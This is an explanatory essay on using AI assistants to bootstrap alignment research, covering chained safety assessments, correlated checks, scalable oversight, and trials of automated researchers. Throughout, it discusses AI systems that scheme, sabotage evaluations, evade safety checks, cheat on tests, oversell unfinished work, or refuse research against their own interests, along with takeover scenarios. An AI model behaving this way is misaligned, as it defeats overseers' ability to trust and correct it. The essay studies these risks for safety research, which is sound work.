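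Wentworth also doubts that people need AI's help with the central problem. Nobody could find the shortest route through a network of a billion points by hand, but people can write a program that does. He thinks people could similarly design an AI that reasons well about safety, even though the safety problems it later handles may be too complicated for them.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful about assistants but doesn't want automation to be the goal. He proposes training language models on feedback from safety researchers, so that the models get better at giving the help these researchers find useful. A researcher would give the model a half-formed argument, and it would reply with criticism or questions. It would also learn when to translate her argument into a formal language for a proof assistant to check. She would stay in the conversation throughout, and the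 project would keep checking that the model was useful for safety work.

Such feedback could address part of Wentworth's worry. If a few researchers habitually ask how someone might misuse a design, the model could learn to raise the question for everyone. But the researchers can't reward it for noticing something that none of them recognizes as important. A commenter on an essay by Carlsmith described a related problem with asking a model whether a paper lacks a key idea. You can usually check an idea it names, but if it says the paper looks fine, you can't easily tell whether it missed something or was trying to please you.

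### Speeding up the wrong research

A critic told Demski that his plan amounted to building a generally useful AI and letting the good people use it first. The critic added that people who plan data centers or try to make AI more powerful would want the same assistant. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would direct most of the improvement toward their work, though he agreed that skill with proof assistants was a more general capability.

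Jan Leike, who favors using AI to automate alignment research, accepted much the same point when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He called it plausible that a slightly different version of such an assistant would speed up AI progress more than alignment. Researchers doing empirical alignment work spend most of their time on tasks that resemble ordinary machine learning. An AI that could do empirical alignment work might therefore already be automating ordinary machine learning.

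Suppose that, without assistants, alignment needs 8 years of work and dangerous capability is 10 years away. The table shows the effects of different speed-ups.

| Case | Years until alignment is ready | Years until dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Alignment 3 times faster, capabilities 4 times | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Both 4 times faster | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Both 4 times faster, except for one year of alignment work | 2.8 | 2.5 |
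| Alignment 3 times faster, capabilities 4 times, except for two years of waiting for chips | 2.7 | 4.0 |

In the second row, the assistants make alignment research three times faster, but it finishes too late because they speed up capabilities research even more. With these starting figures, alignment research finishes first only if its speed-up is more than 80% of the speed-up for capabilities research. Even if both speed up equally, the margin shrinks from two years to six months, which leaves less time for anything that AI doesn't accelerate, such as passing laws.

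Leike expected machine learning research to become automated whether or not anyone built an alignment assistant. If he was right, the first row is no longer an option, and dangerous capability would arrive in 2.5 years. Alignment researchers would finish five and a half years after that without assistants, or two months after it with them. The assistant would then be well worth having but not sufficient, because the alignment work would still finish too late.

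Capabilities research will probably be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can measure how fast a model trains, how well it scores on a test, or how much money it earns, and they can usually recover from a failed experiment and try again. Judging an alignment proposal depends more on people's opinions, and a serious mistake might be permanent.

Carlsmith thinks the difference is smaller for empirical alignment research, which he compares to ordinary science. Problems in judging an AI's work should slow the automation of other fields too, so companies will have a commercial reason to solve them. But a commenter suggested that companies could often avoid judging the individual steps of an AI's work. They could give an AI $100,000 and reward it if it makes $1 billion and a year's investigation finds no wrongdoing. This doesn't work for the worst alignment failure, in which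 the AI takes over and nobody can withhold the reward.

A shortage of computing power could favor alignment research, as the last row of the table shows. Capabilities research may depend more on large training runs, and extra AI researchers can't make chips arrive sooner. How much this would help is uncertain, because many alignment experiments also need chips.

### Who gets the extra labor

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, doubts that companies with AIs capable of research would use them mainly for alignment. Companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, but assign most of their researchers to capabilities. He sees little reason to expect them to assign AIs differently. The first company to build human-level AI would probably have a rival only a few months behind, and could use that as an excuse, as companies do now.

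Companies might answer that the danger is still distant, and that they will change their priorities as it gets closer. Dickens would find this more believable if they were already putting safety first.

A commenter replied that alignment might keep up even if its share of the work stayed the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, 50 of them working on alignment, and gains 100,000 AI researchers of similar ability. If it assigns the same 5% of those to alignment, alignment gains 5,000 researchers and capabilities gains 95,000, so both workforces grow about a hundredfold. Whether this is enough depends on how much each kind of research benefits from the extra labor. If alignment benefits less, the company could make up for it by assigning half of its AI researchers to alignment or pausing capabilities work for a few years. The commenter thought such a pause would help greatly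 but was unlikely.

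## Using one system's help to align the next

Bootstrapping requires more than one useful assistant. Researchers would use the first assistant to align a more capable system, use that system to align the next one, and continue until they could safely build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

Leike proposed a version of this plan in 2022. He pointed out that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that they may not be able to solve alignment completely. He suggested aiming first for a minimum viable product (MVP), a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's alignment MVP is an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

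This system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It could work without access to the open internet, and it wouldn't have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something useful. Leike thought alignment research had more good projects than people to work on them. An organization that could automate the work could therefore make more progress by buying more computing power.

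The plan assumes that good ideas are easier to recognize than to invent. A researcher could then ask an AI for a million ideas and use the best one, but having more ideas doesn't help if she can't tell excellent ones from flawed ones. Leike noted that if people can't recognize a good alignment proposal even with an AI's help, they will also have trouble adopting good proposals from human colleagues.

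The plan descends partly from *iterated amplification*, which Christiano and others had described by 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving each part to a copy of an AI assistant. Engineers then train a new AI to give the whole team's answers in a single step, and copies of the new AI help the person with still harder questions. Proponents hope that each AI inherits the person's aims along with the team's abilities. Leike's assistants have more freedom because they do research and might find an entirely different way to align their successors, but this also gives people more to check.

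Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets a more demanding standard for an alignment MVP, which must safely do every kind of thinking that alignment research involves at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith compares building one with having people do all the research on aligning superintelligence themselves. An alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP. But they might be able to build the MVP and still need its help with the rest of the research.

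Carlsmith accepts that both routes may fail. People would then have to give up on superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. Automated research could still help by producing evidence that the problem is too hard, which might persuade people to stop.

He expects somebody to have AIs capable of alignment research before any AI can take over. An AI able to escape human control could probably also do this research at the level of top experts, and it would eventually need to, to align its own successors. He worries more about whether people could get such an AI to do the research safely.

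### From agent N to agent N+1

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, models the plan as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of agent N work with human researchers to study agent N+1 and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy agent N+1, and it joins the team that studies agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research at each step.

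Agent 0 must not be scheming, because people rely on its evidence about agent 1. The gap in capability between neighboring agents must be small enough for agent N to do the research that agent N+1 requires. Each assessment must be well calibrated, so that about 99% of agents judged 99% likely not to be scheming are in fact not scheming. If agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment of agent N+1 must also include an estimate of whether people can judge that research well enough to assess agent N+2.

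Small risks add up when each system helps align the next. If each step has a 95% chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance that ten steps all succeed is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 60% |

Smaller gaps between agents make each step safer but require more steps. In the last two rows, developers replace each large step with four small ones, each a quarter as risky, and the total risk barely changes. Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps rises.

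These figures give every failure the same weight, but some failures are much worse than others. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a team that can't find a way to align agent N+1 and knows it, and a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded. The first team can stop, so an honest assessment that a step has failed is almost as valuable as a success. Suppose that each of ten steps has a 4% chance of a failure that the team recognizes and a 1% chance of one that it doesn't. The chain then has a 60% chance of reaching the end, a 32% chance of stopping safely and an 8% chance of producing an agent that people wrongly trust. Swapping the two failure probabilities raises the chance of misplaced trust to 32%.

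A later agent might also discover an earlier mistake before the mistake does much harm. But if agent 4 is secretly scheming, it will help write the assessment of agent 5, so people can't count on later agents to correct earlier mistakes.

### How people would check the work

Developers can train an AI directly on people's evaluations of its work, and even if they don't, they need those evaluations to know whether it is improving. Carlsmith describes several ways evaluation can fail. An AI might write what its reviewers want to believe. It might cheat, for example by getting around an automatic test of its code. Or it might produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

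Reviewers can examine the work itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a suspect. The detective believes it partly because of the details and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a good story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be very weak evidence.

This also weakens Leike's comparison with human colleagues. A researcher usually has good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good work, so she only has to check for honest mistakes. If she has less evidence about what an AI is trying to do, she has to check its output more carefully.

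AIs can help with the review by splitting a large question into smaller ones, or by debating each other while a person judges who is right. Researchers call such methods *scalable oversight*, because they are supposed to let people supervise work that they couldn't evaluate alone. Carlsmith thinks the methods probably have a limit. A large team of people hired online for small tasks would probably struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, however well the evaluation was divided among them. But an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, so its reviewers would face an easier task than people trying to supervise a superintelligence.

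To check the process, researchers can study how an AI's behavior carries over from work they can evaluate to work they can't. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that training on levels 1 and 2 would also work at level 3. Researchers can also study the AI's internal workings. If they could read its aims reliably, they would know whether it was doing its best, even on work they couldn't follow.

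A scheming AI could spoil the physics experiment by doing honest work at level 2 and saving its sabotage for level 3.

### Automating the testable research first

Carlsmith thinks that some kinds of alignment research are much easier for people to evaluate than others. The easiest to evaluate is work that aims to raise or lower a single number, such as how often a model cheats. Ordinary science takes more judgment, but experiments and mathematical proofs can test that judgment, and scientists have a fairly good record of agreeing on what they have learned. He puts a lot of alignment research in this group, including an experiment which found that penalizing a model for writing down bad intentions hid its cheating without removing it.

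Carlsmith calls other work *conceptual*, meaning that people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do with philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. In alignment, it includes identifying new dangers, developing proposals that nobody can test yet, and deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments.

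Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on the methods of review:

- They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach the same results.
- They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether a debate between AIs helps those readers.
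- They could simulate a small society, ask AIs to forecast its future, and run the simulation to see which forecasts come true.

People would then use the most successful methods to evaluate conceptual alignment research.

Carlsmith argues that using AI for conceptual research need not be circular, because engineers might build an AI that does this research without doing much of it themselves, just as they might build one that does physics without doing much physics. This is a good answer about ability, since an AI can learn skills that its makers lack, but trust is harder to establish. Someone still has to decide whether a review method that catches planted mistakes in philosophy will also catch real mistakes in a safety assessment, and no experiment fully settles that. Carlsmith grants that the safety case for an alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, because people have to combine many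 kinds of evidence into one judgment. He is cautiously optimistic that they could do this without major conceptual advances.

### How honest agents could still mislead people

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, because they find that even research that looks like routine experimental work involves difficult judgments. They assume for the sake of argument that no agent is scheming, meaning that the agents might sometimes cheat on a test but don't secretly pursue a plan of their own.

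Some research tasks are *crisp*, meaning that experts can agree on whether an answer is right. Writing code for an experiment and proving a theorem are examples. *Fuzzy* tasks have no clear standard of success, but people can still supervise some of them well. For instance, people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state exact rules for deciding. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which people's judgment is systematically wrong, because training an AI on those judgments teaches it the same errors.

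A safety assessment requires several of these tasks. Researchers can't put a powerful agent where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they have to use indirect evidence. They might test its honesty, study its internal workings, or experiment on a weaker model. They then have to judge what the results imply about the agent's behavior in the real world, which questions deserve more research, and how much confidence the combined evidence justifies.

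Searching for bad behavior automatically requires many small judgments, even though the task looks well defined. An agent has to choose which behaviors to look for, build situations that might provoke them, and interpret the results. At first, people would still make the most important judgments. Later, agents would propose new lines of research and write more of the assessments, and people would act more like a foundation that reviews the work it has funded.

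Human scientists also make long-lasting errors of judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. An 1887 experiment by Michelson and Morley and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually led them to abandon the idea. The delay was tolerable in physics, but in alignment, an overly optimistic assessment may lead people to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake.

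Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in agents' research to be harder to find than errors in human research. One is that training on human approval mostly removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent's early reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and similar reports after training contain 5 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones. The total has fallen fivefold, but subtle errors now make up 75% of it instead of 20%. A reviewer who catches only the obvious errors will see a sixteenfold drop.

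Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to prevent once someone has thought of it, but models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a test could reveal its purpose in ways that no reviewer would check.

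AI agents can produce far more research than people can carefully read, and reviewers in a hurry will miss more errors. Those errors may also spread to later work. For example, if an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, every later study that tries to raise scores on that measure will inherit the flaw. Eventually, the arguments for a system's safety may depend on concepts that people don't understand, and people would then be unable to find the errors themselves.

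These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models already oversell unfinished work and cheat on difficult tasks, though people still catch many of these errors fairly easily. Nobody has yet shown that people reviewing agents' alignment research would miss more errors than they would in comparable human work. But the argument does show that good intentions alone would not make an agent's assessments reliable.

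### When many checks share one flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when no individual study is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agent N writes ten papers, each with some evidence that agent N+1 is not scheming. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same wrong theory of how AI models behave, they may all be misleading.

Suppose each of ten checks would miss a scheming agent 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that one shared flaw makes every check useless. The chance that all ten miss the agent is then about 5%, and adding ninety more checks with the same flaw would not reduce it.

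The effect on the final assessment is just as large. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that agent N+1 is scheming, and it then passes all ten checks. If the checks are independent, this chance falls to about one in forty billion. With the possible shared flaw, it falls only to about 1.2%. The ten results are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the results alone which case applies.

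Many studies can share a flaw because copies of one agent have the same training, human reviewers have the same biases, or research teams use the same methods. Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same tool, but others don't appear when papers are compared two at a time. Suppose reports A and B are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, and report C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the reports are independent, but all three are wrong at the same time in a quarter of cases, twice as often as they would be if all three were independent.

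The connections can also change suddenly. Some studies might assume that an agent can't manipulate its own training. If agent N+1 learns to do that, all of those studies become unreliable at once. People could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand, but they would have to trust its choice.

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), from Claude developer Anthropic, proposes a strategy for aligning the first AIs able to do research at about the level of human experts. The strategy relies heavily on varied checks and is named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Engineers would examine a model's internal workings, try to provoke bad behavior, and monitor the model after release. If any check gave a warning, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. Anthropic expects that about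 half a dozen good, largely independent checks would be enough to catch any dangerously misaligned model at this level of ability, but it doesn't claim certainty.

Repeated attempts weaken the checks, because engineers keep training models until one passes, and a misaligned model can pass by evading the checks. Suppose aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass 5% of the time. If 20% of training attempts produce an aligned model, 24% of attempts pass, and about one in six passing models is misaligned. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, about 6% pass, and about five in six passing models are misaligned. Engineers would need about 4 attempts on average to get a passing model in the first case and 17 in the second, so a long run of failures should make them more suspicious of the model that finally passes.

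Anthropic accepts that the severity of this problem depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with. It thinks engineers with excellent and varied checks might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, while those with only two or three checks might fail after a handful of attempts. It also wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models that try to get past all the checks. A success would show that the checks need improvement, but failures would be weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers won't have tried many other kinds of misaligned model.

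The strategy is meant for the early systems in the chain. Anthropic expects it to become unreliable for systems that are substantially better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they might get around the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. Anthropic hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy automated researchers to help them find a better strategy.

### The remedies and their limits

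Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for tasks that people can't evaluate well. Developers could find better ways to evaluate those tasks, or they could train an agent on a similar task that they can evaluate and rely on the skill to transfer. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it would then design good new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent may learn the wrong skill. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has transferred unless they can evaluate the new task, which was the original difficulty. Without better ways to evaluate it, they would need a theory that reliably predicts which skills transfer.

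Bowkis and colleagues also see gaps in the alternative, scalable oversight. If people divide an assessment into smaller questions, some of those questions will still require difficult judgments, such as how much people can learn about agent N+1 from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Dividing the work helps only if people answer the smaller questions more reliably than the large one, and nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

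People then have to put the answers back together. In a mathematical proof this is simple, because the conclusion is true if every step is valid. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods of oversight don't handle this well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineers who write safety cases for other technologies, some of whom recommend *Bayesian belief networks*. These diagrams show how each piece of evidence depends on others and how those connections affect the final probability. They can correct only for the connections that people know about.

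Another proposal is to have an agent turn a large body of research into a few new studies that contain its main lessons. Developers would score these studies by how well a different agent, seeing only them, could predict the conclusions of the original research. People could then examine a few studies closely instead of skimming thousands, and would have fewer connections to track. However, if a mistaken assumption affected all of the original research, a high score would show only that the new studies reproduced its conclusions, including the mistaken ones.

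A reader in the online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggested more practical aids. Software could flag when several projects use the same assumption or dataset, so that reviewers give their evidence less weight. Each research agent could also work with a second agent that tries to prove it wrong. The second agent would be most useful if it were trained differently from the first, because a copy would tend to miss the same errors.

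Researchers can test many of these ideas on problems where somebody already knows the answer. They could ask non-experts to supervise an agent's work in a field where experts can grade the result. They could give agents a research project that people finished after the agents' training data ended, and compare the results. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. This would at least show which kinds of error each kind of review misses. Carlsmith's automated researchers could run many such experiments.

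### The circularity objection

Some critics think the chain can't begin, because an AI good enough to solve alignment would already have to be aligned. Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, makes this argument against a scenario by the AI safety writer Ryan Greenblatt. In the scenario, AIs surpass top human experts at safety research and most other digital research, and they try hard to do what their developers want, even on tasks that nobody can easily check.

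Rogero first argues that these abilities are dangerous in themselves. Given how fast AIs work and how many copies people can run, he thinks these abilities alone might be enough to take over the world. Weaker AIs might be safer, but he doubts they could make meaningful progress on alignment.

Rogero then argues that the AIs would discover that their aims differ from people's. All instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities. An AI that asked a person about every one would never finish anything, and if it asked only about the important ones, it would have to judge for itself which were important. An AI that can reconcile people's competing aims can probably also reconcile its own. It would also be spending the equivalent of years studying what AIs want and why. Rogero sees a more than 90% chance that an AI able to solve alignment would be smart enough to wonder why it should.

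Quoting a colleague, he describes four likely results of asking slightly superhuman AIs to do the work. They might admit they are stumped. They might realize that helping is against their interests, and refuse or sabotage the work. They might be confidently wrong and lead people into disaster. Or they might visibly get nowhere. Any range of ability that avoided all four would be very narrow, and he expects companies to race past it. He gives a 2% chance that they could find that range and stay in it.

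One reply is that people could get useful work even from an AI that knows it is misaligned. Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to control untrusted AIs, commented that he usually has this case in mind, so his hopes don't depend on the AI not knowing its own aims. Carlsmith considers the approach frightening but possible for a short time. People would have to prevent the AI from escaping, manipulating them or secretly underperforming, and check its work for sabotage. He thinks this could work better for experiments and proofs than for conceptual research, where people must rely mostly on their own judgment. The AI's first task should be research that lets people replace it with one that isn't scheming.

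Greenblatt agrees that AIs with these abilities would be dangerous if misaligned, and that they would often come to understand their own motives. But he asks why Rogero assumes that their goals would be misaligned in the first place. Rogero answers that the plan assumes this, because anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need its help to solve alignment.

This answer treats aligning the AI researcher and aligning the superintelligence as the same problem. Greenblatt thinks it might be much easier to align an AI that is only just capable enough to take over safety research than to align a superintelligence. Rogero asked whether he meant an AI that fully shared human values, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Greenblatt said he didn't, and that delegating safety research requires "something much weaker". The AI has to pursue its intended aims reliably while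 people depend on it, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. It also has to accept correction, and must not turn against people once it understands its own motives and options better.

If Greenblatt is right, the plan isn't circular, because the AI at the start of the chain needs less alignment than the one at the end. But it still needs considerably more than the lower grade of alignment, which doesn't require an AI to care about anything. Greenblatt's AI must *try* to do good research even when nobody can tell whether it has. He expects this to be hard to achieve, though he thinks it has a reasonable chance of happening by default and that further work could improve the odds.

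Rogero and Greenblatt therefore disagree mainly about whether partial alignment makes a capable AI safer. Rogero thinks it makes almost no difference until alignment is very nearly complete, since any misaligned AI would have some reason to take power if it could. The theorem about missing values supports this view when an AI pursues a fixed goal as far as possible and nobody can intervene. It applies less to an AI that does limited research tasks and lets people correct it.

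Carlsmith argues that automated researchers might well be of this more limited kind. Alignment research as a whole has a distant goal, but an AI that analyzes one experiment doesn't need to share that goal or know much about the world outside the experiment. In early 2025, he also thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. If automated researchers arrived soon and resembled those models, they might not scheme either. This is less reassuring if Byrnes is right about the planning that new ideas require.

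In a comment on Rogero's essay, Simon Lermen raised a different doubt, comparing alignment to an excavation where nobody knows what lies underground. If it is all sand, enough workers with shovels will eventually clear it, and AIs can supply the workers. But if there is bedrock under the sand, people need a breakthrough by a genius, and workers at the level of ordinary experts might not be enough, however many there are. Early progress would look the same in both cases. An honest AI that reached the bedrock might report that it was stuck, and people can recognize that kind of failure.

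### Whether to depend on the plan

Dickens (2025), in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, objects to the plan without relying on a particular theory of how it would fail. Companies don't know how hard alignment is, but they expect it to be too hard for them to solve alone. They intend to use a method nobody has used before, and failure could kill everyone. He thinks these facts are enough to reject the plan.

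He compares it to planning a moon landing before anyone has invented metalworking. The engineers build their rockets from wood, which the fuel will burn. They don't know what material would survive, but they point out that they used to have only maple and now have oak. Similarly, better results with today's models may not mean developers are getting closer to a method that works for superintelligence.

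The comparison fits a company that intends to go ahead whatever its researchers find, but it fits less well if the company would stop after a bad assessment, as the chain requires. Developers can also test some of their methods on a weaker agent before building a stronger one, whereas the engineers in the example have nothing like the material they need. But Dickens is right that success at the early steps doesn't show how many steps remain or whether the same methods will work for them.

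He also gives what he considers the best defense of the plan. A company might admit that its approach could easily kill everyone, but argue that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence even less carefully. Suppose the company's plan carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 40%. If the rival will certainly build superintelligence unless the company does so first, the company reduces the risk by continuing. But suppose that stopping and publicly explaining the danger would create a 70% chance of an agreement to slow down, under which the risk would be 5%. The total risk would then be 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%, so stopping would be safer than continuing.

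Dickens thinks people who accept this defense are still wrong, but he finds it understandable. He objects that companies don't make it openly. He wants every safety plan to begin by admitting that it is frighteningly risky and by supporting a global halt until someone can prove that superintelligence is safe. He argues that when companies hide the difficulty, other people take the danger less seriously. An agreement to slow down then becomes less likely, and careful developers feel forced to go on with the plan.

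Carlsmith is more willing to rely on automated research, partly because he doubts that countries would keep up a long global pause. But even with a working alignment MVP, he thinks that rushing through the research while AI capabilities were increasing rapidly would be extremely dangerous, and that extra time would still be very valuable.

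## What tests of AI research assistants show

An assistant with the lower grade of alignment has to speed up a person's work without adding danger. Researchers have tested whether assistants speed up work much more than whether they add danger, and mostly on tasks that a computer can score.

### Programmers with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an early trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Software blogger Simon Willison reported a surprising difference between the programmers' estimates and the measured times.

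AI tools have improved greatly since then, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on eight of a programmer's tasks and 80% on two others. If she keeps those two out of the trial, METR would measure a 10% saving, although the average over all ten tasks is 24%.

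People's own estimates are higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first trial was measuring a slowdown around the time of the 2025 estimate. Value isn't the same as speed, but METR also sees reasons to think the estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest ones, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. AI had probably begun to speed up experienced programmers by early 2026, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

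### Agents that work on a measurable problem

Agents can also carry out whole research projects once people have set the problem. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, early 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak in language models with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a much larger study from Anthropic's fellowship program.

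The agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models. These were agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deceiving people, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, revealing private information, hiding uncertainty, and getting a high score without doing the task as intended (reward hacking).

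For each failure, the agents followed the same procedure:

1. Four agents survey the literature and write a shared guide to earlier methods.
2. Five more agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the guide and a leaderboard of the results so far, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it does.
3. A monitoring agent reads the code. It rejects any method that trains on test data or copies the answers of a stronger model.
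4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result. The agent then tries again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closes. A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half of the gap. Each failure has three to five tests, and the agents have to raise the geometric mean of their scores across them. An agent can't do well on this measure if it neglects one test. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives a geometric mean of 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%.

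According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods helped on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had trained, and did well in nearly all audits with Petri, a program that puts a model in invented situations and looks for bad behavior. But when the agents could work on only one test for a failure, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests.

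### What the methods cost the models

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the scoring program also ran three tests of general ability and rejected a method if the model had clearly got worse on any of them. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the program could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

The model's ability to follow detailed instructions fell under the selected method for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one drop could be due to chance, but if the methods had no effect, the probability of ten drops out of ten would be about 1 in 1,024. The results aren't fully independent, because they share the same questions and sometimes the same model, but a real loss still seems likely.

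In one version of the study's abstract, Chen and colleagues wrote that the agents reduced the failures while "preserving general capability", and in another they wrote "largely preserving". According to Anthropic's summary, the methods didn't degrade capabilities. The more cautious "largely preserving" fits the results better.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

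This comparison favors the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after each one. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Suppose every method, human or AI, really closed 50% of the gap, and the measurements had a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 150 agent methods would then appear to close about 63%, and the best of four human ideas about 55%.

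Averages can also overstate the agents' advantage over human ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. But it also reports that the best agent method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues accept that this wasn't a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones. This is a reasonable conclusion from the results, and such a speed-up would be very useful for failures people already know how to measure.

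### Training a slightly stronger model

Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of bootstrapping. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gave the released model.

In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples, which the agent made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

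Chen and colleagues compare the 2,400 examples with two published training recipes for other models, which used roughly 300,000 and more than 1.4 million examples of people's or models' preferences. Anthropic gives the number as "just over 2,000" and calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production training. Production training presumably has to do more than pass this audit, so these ratios are weak evidence of how much of it an agent could replace.

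The agent was also raising its score on the kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability tests.

Even so, this study comes closest to testing one step in the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Agent N reduced known failures in agent N+1, using tests that people had built. It didn't have to discover new failures or judge whether agent N+1 was scheming. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no tests because they are rare or appear only in more capable models. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower than the half-hour ones in this study. Alignment might then improve more slowly than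 capability, even with the agents' help.

### A high score that was hard to transfer

Chen and colleagues built on an earlier experiment in 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. It asked how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AIs more capable than themselves. The score was:

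performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak teacher's accuracy)

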